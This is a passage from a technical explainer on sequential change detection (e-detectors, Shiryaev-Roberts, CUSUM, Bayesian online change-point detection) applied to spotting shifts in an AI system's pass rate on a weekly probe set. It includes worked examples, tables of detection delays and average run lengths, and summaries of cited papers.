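- e-SR, after Shiryaev-Roberts: M_t = F_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)
- e-CUSUM: M_t = F_t × max(M_{t−1}, 1)

Both start at M_0 = 0. In the running example, F_t is the product of the 50 single-task factors in round t. This requires each task's mean, given the results so far, to stay at or below m. That is doubtful when a fixed set mixes easy and hard tasks. Applying the factor once to the whole round's score avoids this problem but gathers evidence much more slowly.

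Shin and colleagues call a non-negative running score M an **e-detector** if, when there is no change, its expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of rounds monitored, under any stopping rule. The e-SR statistic meets this condition because one dollar is paid in each round, and without a change each dollar is worth at most one dollar on average at any later stopping time. The expected balance is therefore at most the expected number of rounds. The e-CUSUM statistic is never larger than e-SR, so it meets the condition too.

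The guarantee on false alarms follows in one line. Let N be the round in which M first reaches the threshold A, and suppose nothing ever changes. Then

ARL = E[N] ≥ E[M_N] ≥ A.

The first inequality is the definition of an e-detector, and the second holds because the balance is at least A when the alarm goes off. If there is a chance that the alarm never goes off, the ARL is infinite and the claim still holds. A threshold of 200, or 5.3 on the logarithmic scale, therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 200 without simulation. This ARL is measured in deposits, so if the evaluator deposited a dollar with each task instead of each round, the same threshold would guarantee an ARL of only 200 tasks, or four rounds.

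The same reasoning limits the chance of an early false alarm. After 50 rounds without a change, the expected balance is at most 50, so the chance that the balance has reached A by then is at most 50/A. With A = 1,000, that limit is 5%, far below the chance of a false alarm from repeating a 5% test every round.

Because of overshoot, the actual ARL is often longer than the guaranteed one. Du and colleagues found that for normal data and a shift of half a standard deviation, a Shiryaev-Roberts threshold of 75 already gives an ARL of 100. For e-CUSUM the gap can be far larger. Shin and colleagues give the extreme case in which the factor always equals 1, so the scores carry no evidence. The e-SR balance then grows by one each round and reaches 200 in round 200, while e-CUSUM stays at 1. An evaluator who knows the baseline well can find a lower e-CUSUM threshold by simulation. Without that knowledge,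 Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR, which raises an alarm at least as early at the same threshold.

In their basketball example, the e-SR procedure raised an alarm almost 11 months before e-CUSUM. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning or losing margins from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before the change. Both procedures used a threshold of 1,000, which guaranteed an ARL of more than 12 seasons. The e-SR alarm came on 10 March 2015, in the season when LeBron James returned to the team, and the e-CUSUM alarm came on 6 February 2016.

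An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so averaging over several values of λ keeps the guarantee. Taking the maximum over λ, as the GLR does, may not keep it. The evaluator may also estimate the changed rate as the data come in, provided the estimate in each factor uses only earlier observations.

Shin and colleagues simulated a rise in a pass rate from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500 observations. A CUSUM given both rates and an exactly tuned threshold had a worst average delay of 91 observations, and a tuned GLR had one of 124. The mixture e-SR procedure performed well overall, even though it was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and used the ready-made threshold of 500. When the change came late, near observation 500, its average delay was even shorter than the CUSUM's, probably because its statistic had been accumulating for hundreds of observations. The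 simulation covered only one pair of rates, and CUSUM remains the best procedure by the worst-case measure.

### When the baseline is unknown as well

An e-detector of this kind still requires the evaluator to specify a ceiling m on the baseline mean and the direction of the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes both requirements. It defines a change as a move from any distribution to any other. The e-detectors are called "non-partitioned" because the evaluator doesn't divide the possible distributions into acceptable and changed ones beforehand.

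The method treats every possible constant rate as a candidate for "nothing has changed". For each candidate, the evaluator computes a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic that grows when the scores depart from that rate in either direction. The detector tracks the smallest of these statistics and raises an alarm when it reaches A. If the system has stayed at some constant rate, the statistic for that rate has an ARL of at least A by the usual bound. The smallest statistic can't exceed that one, so it can't reach A any sooner. The detector's ARL is therefore at least A, whatever the constant rate is.

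In the running example, not knowing the baseline delays the alarm. The system passed 133 of 350 tasks over the seven rounds, or 38%, and a constant rate of 38% fits the whole series fairly well. Against that constant rate, the summed evidence for a change is at most about 14, far short of the 200 needed for an alarm. An evaluator who knew the baseline was 30% would already have raised the alarm.

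An evaluator who doesn't know the baseline pass rate beforehand must estimate it from the rounds before the change. A long stretch at 30% rules out candidate baselines around 38% and 45%, and the later scores then rule out 30%. Saha and Ramdas prove that, under some conditions on the distributions, the detection delay approaches what a known baseline would allow when this stretch is long enough relative to the logarithm of A. If the change to 45% comes in the first round, no method can detect it, because there are no earlier scores to compare with.

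Their main results assume independent scores from one fixed distribution before the change and another after it, although an appendix treats a simple case of dependent data. They also offer a stricter version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. This version gives each later deposit less weight, so its delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

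## How does Bayesian online change-point detection work on pass counts?

Bayesian online change-point detection gives the evaluator probabilities, such as a 61% chance that the ability has changed, whereas CUSUM gives a score to compare with a threshold. The standard form of CUSUM also requires the old and new pass rates in advance. The Bayesian method can learn both rates from the data, but evaluators have to state beforehand how often they expect changes and which pass rates are plausible after a change.

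Adams and MacKay named the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). Fearnhead and Liu derived essentially the same procedure in *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems* (2007). In *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Mellor and Shapiro credit the two teams with working independently.

### A probability for every run length

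The **run length** is the number of rounds since the last change. It either grows by one or returns to zero each round. The evaluator can't observe it, so the method assigns a probability to every possible run length and updates these probabilities after each round.

The **hazard** is the prior chance that the current run ends after a given number of rounds. If g(τ) is the prior probability that a run lasts exactly τ rounds, the hazard after τ rounds is g(τ) divided by the probability that a run lasts at least τ rounds. When run lengths follow a geometric distribution, the hazard is a constant h. With h = 1/50, each round has a 2% chance of a change, and changes are 50 rounds apart on average.

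The **predictive probability** π_r(x_t) is the probability of the new score x_t if the current run has lasted r rounds. It uses only the scores from those r rounds, because earlier scores came from a different distribution.

With x_1:t for all the scores up to round t, Adams and MacKay's update is

P(r_t = r + 1, x_1:t) = P(r_{t−1} = r, x_1:t−1) × π_r(x_t) × (1 − h)

P(r_t = 0, x_1:t) = Σ_r P(r_{t−1} = r, x_1:t−1) × π_r(x_t) × h.

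The first line extends each run by one round. The second sums the probability that the run has just ended over all its possible lengths. Dividing the results by their total gives the probability of each run length after round t.

In this version, a change comes after round t, so the old run still predicts that round's score. With a constant hazard, the probability that r_t = 0 therefore always equals h, whatever the scores are, and an evaluator who watches only that probability will never see an alarm. Fearnhead and Liu place the possible change before the round, so if a change occurs, the new segment's prior predicts the round's score. Both versions describe the same process, one step apart. The example below uses Fearnhead and Liu's order, so each round's score immediately counts as evidence for or against a change just before it.

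### The beta-binomial model

The natural prior on the pass rate is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, under which all pass rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After s passes and f failures, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f), so the evaluator needs to store only two counts for each possible run.

To predict the next round of n tasks, the evaluator averages the binomial distribution over all the pass rates that the beta distribution allows. The result is the beta-binomial distribution:

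P(x passes) = C(n, x) × B(x + a, n − x + b) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x tasks out of n, and B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). The distribution is wider than a binomial one because the pass rate is uncertain. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 50 has probability 1/51.

### Three rounds of 23 passes

Suppose ten baseline rounds have produced 150 passes in 500 attempts, and the next three rounds produce 23 passes each, or 46%. The hazard is 1/50, and a new segment starts with a uniform prior. We assume that the ability didn't change during the ten baseline rounds. (If they had 15 passes each, running the method over them from the start would put about 2% on a change somewhere among them.)

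Starting from a uniform prior, the baseline rounds give Beta(151, 351) for the old pass rate. The probability of 23 passes in round 11 is then

C(50, 23) × B(174, 378) / B(151, 351) = 0.0085

if nothing has changed, and 1/51 = 0.0196 if a new segment has just begun. The scores therefore favour a change by a factor of 2.3, but the hazard favours no change by 49 to 1.

For each candidate, the next table multiplies the probability carried over from the previous round by the hazard factor and the predictive probability. The last column is this product divided by the round's total. A new candidate starts with a probability of 1, the total for all existing runs, because a change can end any of them.

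| Round | Latest change | Carried over | Hazard factor | Predictive probability | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | 1 | 0.98 | 0.00850 | 0.00833 | 95.5% |
| 11 | Round 11 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01961 | 0.00039 | 4.5% |
| 12 | None | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.01335 | 0.01249 | 76.1% |
| 12 | Round 11 | 0.045 | 0.98 | 0.08023 | 0.00354 | 21.5% |
| 12 | Round 12 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01961 | 0.00039 | 2.4% |
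| 13 | None | 0.761 | 0.98 | 0.01877 | 0.01399 | 39.2% |
| 13 | Round 11 | 0.215 | 0.98 | 0.09219 | 0.01945 | 54.5% |
| 13 | Round 12 | 0.024 | 0.98 | 0.08023 | 0.00188 | 5.3% |
| 13 | Round 13 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01961 | 0.00039 | 1.1% |

The probability of a change since the baseline is 4.5% after the first of the three rounds, 23.9% after the second and 60.8% after the third. A normal approximation gives roughly 5%, 27% and 66%. These estimates are slightly too high because the approximation underestimates how often an unchanged system would reach 23 passes.

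Most of the growth comes from the candidate that dates the change to round 11. In round 11, its prediction was based only on the uniform prior. By round 13, its prediction also uses two rounds of 23 passes each, which raises its predictive probability for another 23 from 0.020 to 0.092. Meanwhile, the probability of a change in the latest round falls from 4.5% to 1.1%. An alarm rule should therefore add up the probabilities of all the candidates since the baseline instead of checking only the newest.

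If the scores stayed at 23, the probability of a change would reach 86% after a fourth round and 95% after a fifth. A CUSUM designed for a rise from 30% to 45% would have crossed its threshold of 5.3 in the second round, but that design requires specifying both rates in advance.

### What the probabilities add

The evaluator didn't have to specify the new pass rate in advance. If the change came in round 11, the 69 passes in 150 attempts since then give a Beta(70, 82) posterior for the new rate, with a mean of 46% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. That estimate helps the evaluator decide how urgent a full assessment is.

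The same calculation detects losses as well as gains. After the ten baseline rounds, a single round with two or fewer passes would raise the probability of a change to at least 95%, as would a round with 30 or more. An evaluator who cares only about gains can check the direction of the change afterwards or choose a prior that excludes lower pass rates.

The method also estimates when the change happened and how certain that estimate is. After round 13, if there has been a change, there is a 90% chance that the latest one came in round 11. If the series were less clear, the probability would be spread over several rounds, and the evaluator would have to look for the cause in more than one update.

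### How much depends on the prior

The next table repeats the example with other assumptions. The Beta(9, 11) prior for the new rate has a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

| Hazard | Old pass rate | Prior for the new rate | After round 11 | After round 12 | After round 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | learned from 500 results | uniform | 20% | 64% | 90% |
| 1/50 | learned from 500 results | uniform | 4.5% | 24% | 61% |
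| 1/200 | learned from 500 results | uniform | 1.1% | 7% | 28% |
| 1/50 | learned from 500 results | Beta(9, 11) | 12% | 51% | 84% |
| 1/50 | known to be 30% | uniform | 6% | 44% | 92% |

The same scores can give a 28% or a 90% chance of a change, depending on the hazard h, because three rounds are too few to outweigh a strong prior about how rare changes are. When there has been at most one change, the odds of a change are proportional to h/(1 − h).

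A uniform prior spreads probability over pass rates that few updates would produce, such as 5% or 95%. It gives 23 passes a probability of only 2%, compared with 6% under Beta(9, 11). The narrower Beta(9, 11) prior speeds up detection of a moderate rise but slows detection of a steep fall. If the pass rate dropped to about 5% and the first round had 2 passes, the probability of a change would be 98% under the uniform prior but only about 12% under Beta(9, 11).

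Not knowing the old rate exactly weakens the evidence for a change even more than the vague prior does. To allow for the possibility that the ability hasn't changed, the method also uses the new scores to update its estimate of the old rate, which rises from 30% to 34% over the three rounds. Each score of 23 therefore makes the next one less surprising for an unchanged system. More baseline rounds would reduce this effect, provided the ability was constant during them.

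Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, found a similar sensitivity in real data. They monitored firewall traffic with a model for normally distributed data. The detector reported 15 changes in 360 hourly measurements with default prior settings, but only 3 when they set the prior's centre and spread from the first few data points. For 21,600 measurements taken every minute, the count fell from 1,280 to 86. Wang and colleagues regard the excess as false positives, though these counts alone don't show which reported changes were real.

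The evaluator can also treat the hazard as unknown. Mellor and Shapiro use a method by Wilson and colleagues that gives the hazard its own beta distribution, based on how many changes have occurred so far. The method has to track every combination of run length and number of past changes, so the number of cases grows with the square of the number of rounds. Estimating the hazard also requires a history of changes. One change in 100 rounds doesn't distinguish well between hazards of 1/50 and 1/200, so the prior on the hazard would still matter.

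### Why 95% is not a 5% false-alarm rate

If changes arrive at the assumed hazard and new pass rates follow the assumed prior, then across a population of systems, a change has happened in 95% of the cases where the method gives a posterior probability of 95%. A false-alarm rate describes only systems that haven't changed, and in those every alarm is false, however high the posterior.

If the assumed hazard is wrong, the stated probability of a change won't match the share of alarms that are correct, even across the whole population. Suppose the method gives a 95% probability of a change with a hazard of 1/50, but changes occur once in 1,000 rounds. The odds of 19 to 1 must then be divided by about 20, so the correct probability is about 48% and slightly more than half of such alarms would be false.

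In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev studied the ideal case, in which the change has a constant, known hazard and the distributions before and after it are also known. The aim is to minimise the average delay while keeping the probability of an alarm before the change below a limit α. He proved that the best rule is to raise the alarm when the posterior probability of a change first reaches a fixed threshold. A threshold of 1 − α is always high enough to meet the limit.

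With O_t for the posterior odds of a change and Λ_t for the likelihood ratio of round t,

O_t = (O_{t−1} + h)/(1 − h) × Λ_t.

If the pass rates before and after the change are known to be 30% and 45%, a round of 23 passes has a likelihood ratio of 16.7. With a hazard h of 1/50, the probability that the change has happened is 25%, 86% and 99% after the three rounds, much higher than when the rates are unknown. Dividing the odds by h and letting h approach zero turns this formula into the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion.

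Shiryaev's limit on the probability of a false alarm also leads to a guaranteed ARL. Suppose an unchanged system would produce an alarm in round N. Under the prior, the chance that no change has come by then is (1 − h)^N. Averaged over N, this is the probability of a false alarm, so with a 95% threshold it is at most 0.05. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least (1 − h)^ARL. It follows that

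ARL ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − h).

With a 95% threshold, the lower bound on the ARL is 28 rounds for a hazard of 1/10, 148 for 1/50 and 598 for 1/200, so it depends heavily on the hazard the evaluator chooses. The bound holds only if the evaluator knows the baseline, but the evaluator does not need to know how often changes really occur. The actual ARL may be longer than the bound, so calibration is still useful.

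### Setting the alarm on unchanged rounds

To calibrate the alarm for an ARL of 200, the evaluator simulates many series in which the pass rate never changes and runs the detector on each until the probability of a change crosses a trial threshold. If the average time to an alarm is below 200 rounds, the evaluator raises the threshold. Because 500 baseline results leave the pass rate uncertain by about 2 percentage points, the evaluator should draw a separate constant rate for each series from Beta(151, 351). If there is a long record of real rounds without a change, the evaluator can resample those rounds instead of relying on the binomial model.

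In *Bagel*, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) calibrated their detector for simulated data by generating 500 series of 2,000 observations without a change and choosing the threshold at which 5% of the series produced an alarm.

Yang and colleagues' method allows for at most one change. Unusually, it keeps the prior probability q that the change has already happened constant over time and moves only the possible dates forward. With a constant hazard of 1/50, this probability would pass 50% after 35 rounds, even if the monitor had seen nothing suspicious. Yang and colleagues argue that continued monitoring is itself evidence against an early change, because the evaluator would probably have detected it and intervened.

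With q fixed, an alarm at a posterior of c is equivalent to an alarm when the Bayes factor reaches

c(1 − q) / ((1 − c)q).

The Bayes factor is the average likelihood ratio over all possible dates and sizes of change. To raise an alarm at a posterior threshold of c = 95%, it must reach 19 if the prior probability of a change, q, is 50%, and 931 if q is 2%. After calibration, the choice of q doesn't affect the alarms, because the threshold changes to offset it. The priors on the size and date of the change still affect the test.

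Yang and colleagues also applied the detector to a week of Microsoft Azure's records of requests to language models. They monitored the average number of tokens generated per coding request in five-minute intervals, which measures workload rather than ability. They assumed that nothing changed on the first day, simulated six-day series from it, and set the threshold so that 10% of those series produced an alarm. In the real data, the detector raised three alarms and estimated that the changes had occurred 7, 278 and 20 intervals earlier. The change detected after 278 intervals was in the daily rhythm, which takes longer to show than a jump in level. After each alarm, they took the most probable date as the time of the change and used the data since then as the new baseline. The true changes were not labeled, so the example can't establish the false-alarm rate or the detection delay.

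Some researchers have sought guarantees that don't depend on simulation. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) notes that work on the Bayesian method had seldom analysed its false-alarm rate and detection delay. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020), Alami, Maillard and Féraud changed the algorithm to make such an analysis possible. While nothing changes, most of the weight stays on the forecast that uses all the data since the last restart. When the weight shifts to a forecast with a later starting point, the detector signals a change and restarts.

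Alami and colleagues proved bounds on false alarms and detection delay when the rates before and after the change are both unknown, and showed that the delay matches a known lower limit. According to *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), the evaluator can choose any δ between 0 and 1, and the detector will make no false alarm with probability at least 1 − δ. Unlike an ARL, this guarantee limits the chance of even one false alarm.

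### Memory and pruning

Each round adds a possible time for the latest change, so after 1,000 rounds the exact method has about 1,000 candidates to update. The work per round grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the total work grows with the square of that number. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the tail of the run-length distribution when the tail's total probability is below a limit such as 0.0001. The average work per round then depends on the typical run length, though a very long run can still require a lot of memory.

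Wang and colleagues keep candidates in a fixed-size buffer and remove the least probable one whenever it overflows. In their tests, ten candidates were enough for stable results. Fearnhead and Liu keep every candidate above a certain weight and choose randomly among the rest. They increase the weight of each randomly chosen survivor so that, on average, every candidate keeps its previous probability.

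The least probable candidate date may later become the best explanation, so removing it can be a mistake. In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, the change came at observation 1,500. By observation 1,600, a method that kept only 50 candidates had discarded dates that would have been among the most probable at observation 2,000. Yang and colleagues propose merging neighbouring dates that have similar estimates of the new distribution, so that every date keeps a probability.

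Yang and colleagues compared pruning and merging on a change in the mean of normally distributed data with unknown variance, again keeping 50 candidates. The exact method and merging both took 282 observations on average to detect the change, while pruning took 306. Pruning harmed the dating of the change much more than the speed of detection. For date ranges meant to contain the change with 95% probability, the actual probability was off by an average of 57 percentage points under pruning and 0.3 points under merging.

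An evaluator with a small probe set can avoid these approximations. The exact method for pass counts stores only two counts and a probability for each candidate, and an ordinary laptop can update them all in well under a second, even after 10,000 rounds.

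## How long does detection take for a given rate of false alarms?

An evaluator who has chosen a probe set and a rise to look for still has to set the threshold, which trades the ARL against the detection delay. When the ARL is long, the best possible trade-off follows a simple formula:

shortest worst-case delay ≈ ln(ARL) / information per round

A rise in the pass rate from 30% to 45% adds 2.49 to the log-likelihood ratio per round on average. If the average run length (ARL) between false alarms is set to 200 rounds, the detection delay is therefore about ln(200)/2.49 = 5.3/2.49 = 2.1 rounds.

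### What counts as the worst case

The delay depends partly on the scores just before the change. If a few lucky rounds have already raised the CUSUM statistic to 4, one more good score sets off the alarm, whereas reaching the threshold from zero takes longer.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, compared tests in a way that doesn't depend on such luck. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls his measure the "worst-worst-case" delay. It is the average delay over the scores after the change, given the change point and earlier scores that make that average longest. The first changed round counts as one, so the delay is always at least one. Under Lorden's criterion, the best test has the smallest worst-case delay among all tests whose ARL meets a required minimum.

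The worst history for CUSUM is one that leaves the statistic at zero, as *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) explains for the continuous-time version. This worst case is also the usual one in the running example, where CUSUM is at zero after about five out of six baseline rounds.

Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic. Pollak proposed a less pessimistic one, which averages over the scores before the change and takes the worst case only over change points. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), CUSUM is also asymptotically optimal by Pollak's measure, so the formula holds for both.

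### Why the delay grows with the logarithm

Suppose a test has an ARL of at least γ and usually detects a change within d rounds. If we divide time into blocks of d rounds, then in at least one block the chance of a false alarm on an unchanged system is at most about d/γ. Otherwise, false alarms would come too often for the ARL to reach γ. Ram and Ramdas (2026) use this step to prove a lower bound in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*.

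Now let the change come at the start of that block. The scores that set off the alarm there must be common at 45% but have a probability of at most d/γ at 30%. Their likelihood ratio must therefore be around γ/d. In d rounds the log-likelihood ratio grows to d times the information per round on average, so

d × information per round ≥ ln(γ/d), approximately.

For a long ARL, ln d is small beside ln γ, which leaves the formula.

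CUSUM reaches this limit. A threshold of ln γ guarantees an ARL of at least γ, and after a change the statistic rises towards the threshold at an average rate equal to the information per round. Lorden proved that no test does better to first order as the ARL grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes how he reduced the problem to one-sided tests. The evaluator starts a new test in every round, each with at most a 1/γ chance of ever ending in a false alarm, and raises the alarm as soon as any of them ends. The ARL is then at least γ, and the delay is at most the time that the test started at the change point takes to end.

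Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved a stronger result that doesn't require a long ARL. If the evaluator sets CUSUM's threshold so that the ARL exactly equals the floor, no other test that meets the floor has a smaller worst-case delay. Both results assume that the rounds are independent and that the evaluator knows the score distributions before and after the change. Real probe scores fit these assumptions only roughly, so the delays below are the best an evaluator can expect when the assumptions hold.

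### Delays in the running example

The next table applies the formula to four rises from the 30% baseline. In each row, the evaluator has designed CUSUM for that rise.

| Rise | Information per round | Delay, ARL floor 50 | Delay, ARL floor 200 | Delay, ARL floor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, to 35% | 0.29 | 13.5 rounds | 18.3 rounds | 23.9 rounds |
| 10 points, to 40% | 1.13 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
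| 15 points, to 45% | 2.49 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 20 points, to 50% | 4.36 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

These figures are first-order approximations, and the 0.9 rounds in the last row is impossible because no test can raise an alarm before the first changed round is over. For the 15-point rise at a threshold of 5.3, calculating with the binomial probabilities gives an average delay of about 2.9 rounds instead of 2.1, mainly because the test statistic overshoots the threshold.

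Overshoot also raises the true ARL at this threshold to roughly 950 rounds, nearly five times the floor. An evaluator who trusts the binomial model could lower the threshold to 3.7, which gives an ARL of about 230 rounds and a delay of about 2.3 rounds.

For small rises, the formula overstates the delay an evaluator has to accept. A CUSUM designed for a 5-point rise moves slowly, so in 200 rounds it has far fewer separate chances of a false alarm. By a standard approximation, its ARL at a threshold of 5.3 is about 1,700 rounds. Lowering the threshold until the ARL is 200 cuts the delay from 18 rounds to about 11. This doesn't contradict Lorden's bound, which becomes exact only as the ARL grows without limit.

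The Shewhart chart with a cut-off of 26 passes has a similar ARL but takes five rounds on average to detect the rise to 45%, compared with 2.9 for CUSUM. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) notes that the two methods are the same test when the ARL is short enough. In the running example, they are the same only up to an ARL of about seven rounds, which is too short to be useful for monitoring.

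### What a longer ARL or a larger probe set costs

Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Going from an ARL of 200 to 1,000 raises the threshold by ln 5 ≈ 1.6, which delays detection of the 15-point rise by about two thirds of a round. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, checked the relationship by simulation on normally distributed data with a shift of half a standard deviation. The delay grew linearly with the natural logarithm of the ARL, at the rate the formula predicts, 8 observations per unit. A tenfold increase in the ARL therefore added about 18 observations, whether it started from 100 or from 1,000.

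The size of the change affects the delay far more than the false-alarm rate does. Information per round grows roughly with the square of the shift, so halving the rise makes the delay about four times as long. The delay is 1.2 rounds for a 20-point rise, 4.7 for 10 points and 18.3 for 5. With 50 tasks and weekly rounds, detecting a 5-point rise takes months, and a stricter or looser false-alarm rate changes that only by weeks.

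More tasks per round also shorten the delay. With an ARL floor of 200, detecting the 15-point rise takes about 106 graded tasks after the change, whether they come as 4.3 rounds of 25, 2.1 rounds of 50 or about one round of 100. Doubling the probe set therefore halves the delay in rounds, but this gain stops once the delay approaches a single round. A larger set also requires more tasks in every round before the change.

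Running the rounds more often also shortens the delay, but the evaluator must convert the ARL to the new schedule. An ARL of 200 weekly rounds becomes 1,400 daily rounds, and the threshold that guarantees it rises from 5.3 to 7.2. The delay is then 2.9 rounds, or about three days instead of about fifteen, but daily testing requires seven times as many tasks. The calculation treats each day's results as new evidence, which is optimistic if the system gives nearly the same answers to the same 50 tasks every day.

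### How to read an ARL

It is tempting to read an ARL of 200 weekly rounds as almost four years without a false alarm. But 200 is an average, and the waiting times scatter widely around it. Each time CUSUM returns to zero, the process starts afresh with the same small chance of reaching the threshold before the next return. Waiting times of this kind are approximately exponential, so the chance of a false alarm within n rounds is about

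1 − e^(−n/ARL).

| Weekly rounds without a change | Chance of a false alarm, ARL 200 | Chance of a false alarm, ARL 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 52 (one year) | 23% | 5% |
| 139 | 50% | 13% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% |

With weekly probes and an ARL of 200, nearly one evaluator in four would order an unnecessary full assessment in the first year. Half would do so within 139 weeks, well before the 200-week average. If a system changes every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, and is probed after each change, 200 rounds take six weeks.

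The exponential pattern depends on the test and does not follow from the ARL alone. An ARL constrains only the average time to a false alarm, so a test can raise many false alarms early if a few very long waits bring the average up, as *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) points out. Suppose an evaluator flips a coin at the start, raises an alarm in round 1 if it lands heads, and otherwise waits until round 399. The ARL is (1 + 399)/2 = 200 rounds, but half of all unchanged systems trigger an alarm in round 1.

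Ramdas (2026) constructs a subtler case in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*. Each observation contains an infinite sequence of bits. Before the change, one bit in an unknown position is always 1 and the others are random; afterwards, all the bits are random. No test on a fixed number of observations can separate the changed distribution from all possible baselines. Even so, one rule has an ARL between γ and γ + 2 and a worst-case delay of at most two rounds.

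The rule picks a position at random and raises the alarm when that bit is 0, or at a distant deadline if that never happens. If the pick has a 1% chance of being right and γ is 200, then 99% of unchanged systems trigger an alarm after two rounds on average. In the other 1%, the alarm comes at round 20,000, which brings the overall average above 200. The delay is short only because the alarm almost always comes quickly, with or without a change.

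To exclude such rules, Ramdas also requires the chance of a false alarm in the first n rounds to be at most n/γ, for every n. The coin-flip rule fails this requirement immediately, while CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts with a guaranteed threshold meet it. Ramdas proves that, under this requirement, a test whose delay grows only with ln γ exists exactly when a countable list of fixed-length tests can distinguish every possible changed distribution from all the baselines. Pass rates of 30% and 45% easily meet that condition.

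The requirement also yields a lower bound on the delay that applies at any ARL, not just in the limit. If μ is the average delay when the change comes in the first round, then

information per round × μ + ln μ + 1 ≥ ln γ.

For an ARL of 200, a slightly sharper version of this bound puts the minimum detection delay at 7.9, 3.0, 1.7 and 1.1 rounds for the four rises in the table. The tuned CUSUM takes 11 rounds to detect a 5-point rise, which is therefore not far from the minimum.

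Ramdas's theory also covers a baseline known only within a range. To first order, the information per round is the divergence of the new rate from the nearest rate in that range. If the baseline could be anywhere from 25% to 35%, a rise to 45% gives 1.06 per round, compared with 2.49 for a baseline known to be 30%, and the delay at an ARL of 200 grows from 2.1 rounds to 5.0. If the baseline could be anything up to 30%, the nearest rate is still 30%, so the delay stays at 2.1 rounds.

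### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

A test with a finite ARL will almost surely raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some evaluators may want a stronger guarantee, such as a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising one.

In the savings-account picture, a test with a guaranteed ARL deposits a new dollar every round. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) instead divides a single dollar among all future rounds. As with the gambler's single dollar in the SPRT, the chance that this account ever reaches 20 dollars on an unchanged system is at most 5%. The shares must add up to one dollar, so they have to shrink over time. The paper's shares shrink about as slowly as possible, but the share for round 500 is still only about 0.004 cents. A late change therefore takes longer to detect, because a tiny share has to grow to 20 dollars.

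With their shares and the known pass rates of the running example, the first-order delays are:

| Change point | Log-likelihood ratio needed | Delay for a 15-point rise | Delay for a 5-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4.0 | 1.6 rounds | 14 rounds |
| Round 50 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 35 |
| Round 500 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 46 |
| Round 5,000 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 56 |

With an average run length to false alarm (ARL) of at least 200, the detection delays are 5.3, 2.1 and 18 rounds wherever the change point lies. The lifetime guarantee adds little delay if the change comes at the start, but more than doubles the delay if the change comes after 500 rounds.

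No method that limits the chance of a false alarm to α over all rounds can avoid this growth. Liu and colleagues prove that for any late round t, some change point between t and 2t has an expected delay of at least the order of ln(t/α) divided by the information per round, even if the evaluator knows the distributions before and after the change. This is because α has to be shared among all blocks of rounds, so some late block gets almost none of it. For α = 5%, their lower bound is less than a quarter of that ratio, so it shows how the delay grows but not its exact length.

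A poor design can make late changes much slower to detect than this. Liu and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one that adjusts a single running bet and tends to lose money while nothing changes. On normally distributed data with a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier detector's median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 unchanged observations. The new detector's delay grew by about 2 to 4 observations each time the unchanged period became 2.7 times as long. In a test on photographs, the new detector took 51 images to detect corruption that began after 8,000 clean images, and the earlier one took 245.

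For most probe sets, an ARL is the more natural target. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary assessment, after which the evaluator restarts the monitor, so the main concern is how often false alarms occur. The lifetime guarantee suits an alarm that triggers something hard to undo, such as withdrawing a product.

An evaluator can also limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives CUSUM thresholds for this purpose, and *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* describes a related limit for every time window of a given length. Under the n/γ bound, limiting the chance to 5% over a year of weekly rounds requires γ = 52/0.05 = 1,040. This raises the threshold from 5.3 to 6.9 and, by the first-order formula, increases the time to detect the rise to 45% from 2.1 rounds to 2.8.

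## What does noise in language-model scores do to the tests?

The delays and average run lengths (ARLs) in the running example are based on a binomial model, in which a round is 50 independent tasks with the same chance of a pass. Real scores can vary less than this model predicts, which makes a test slower to detect a change than it needs to be. They can also vary more, which makes false alarms come sooner than the evaluator planned.

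### Where the noise comes from

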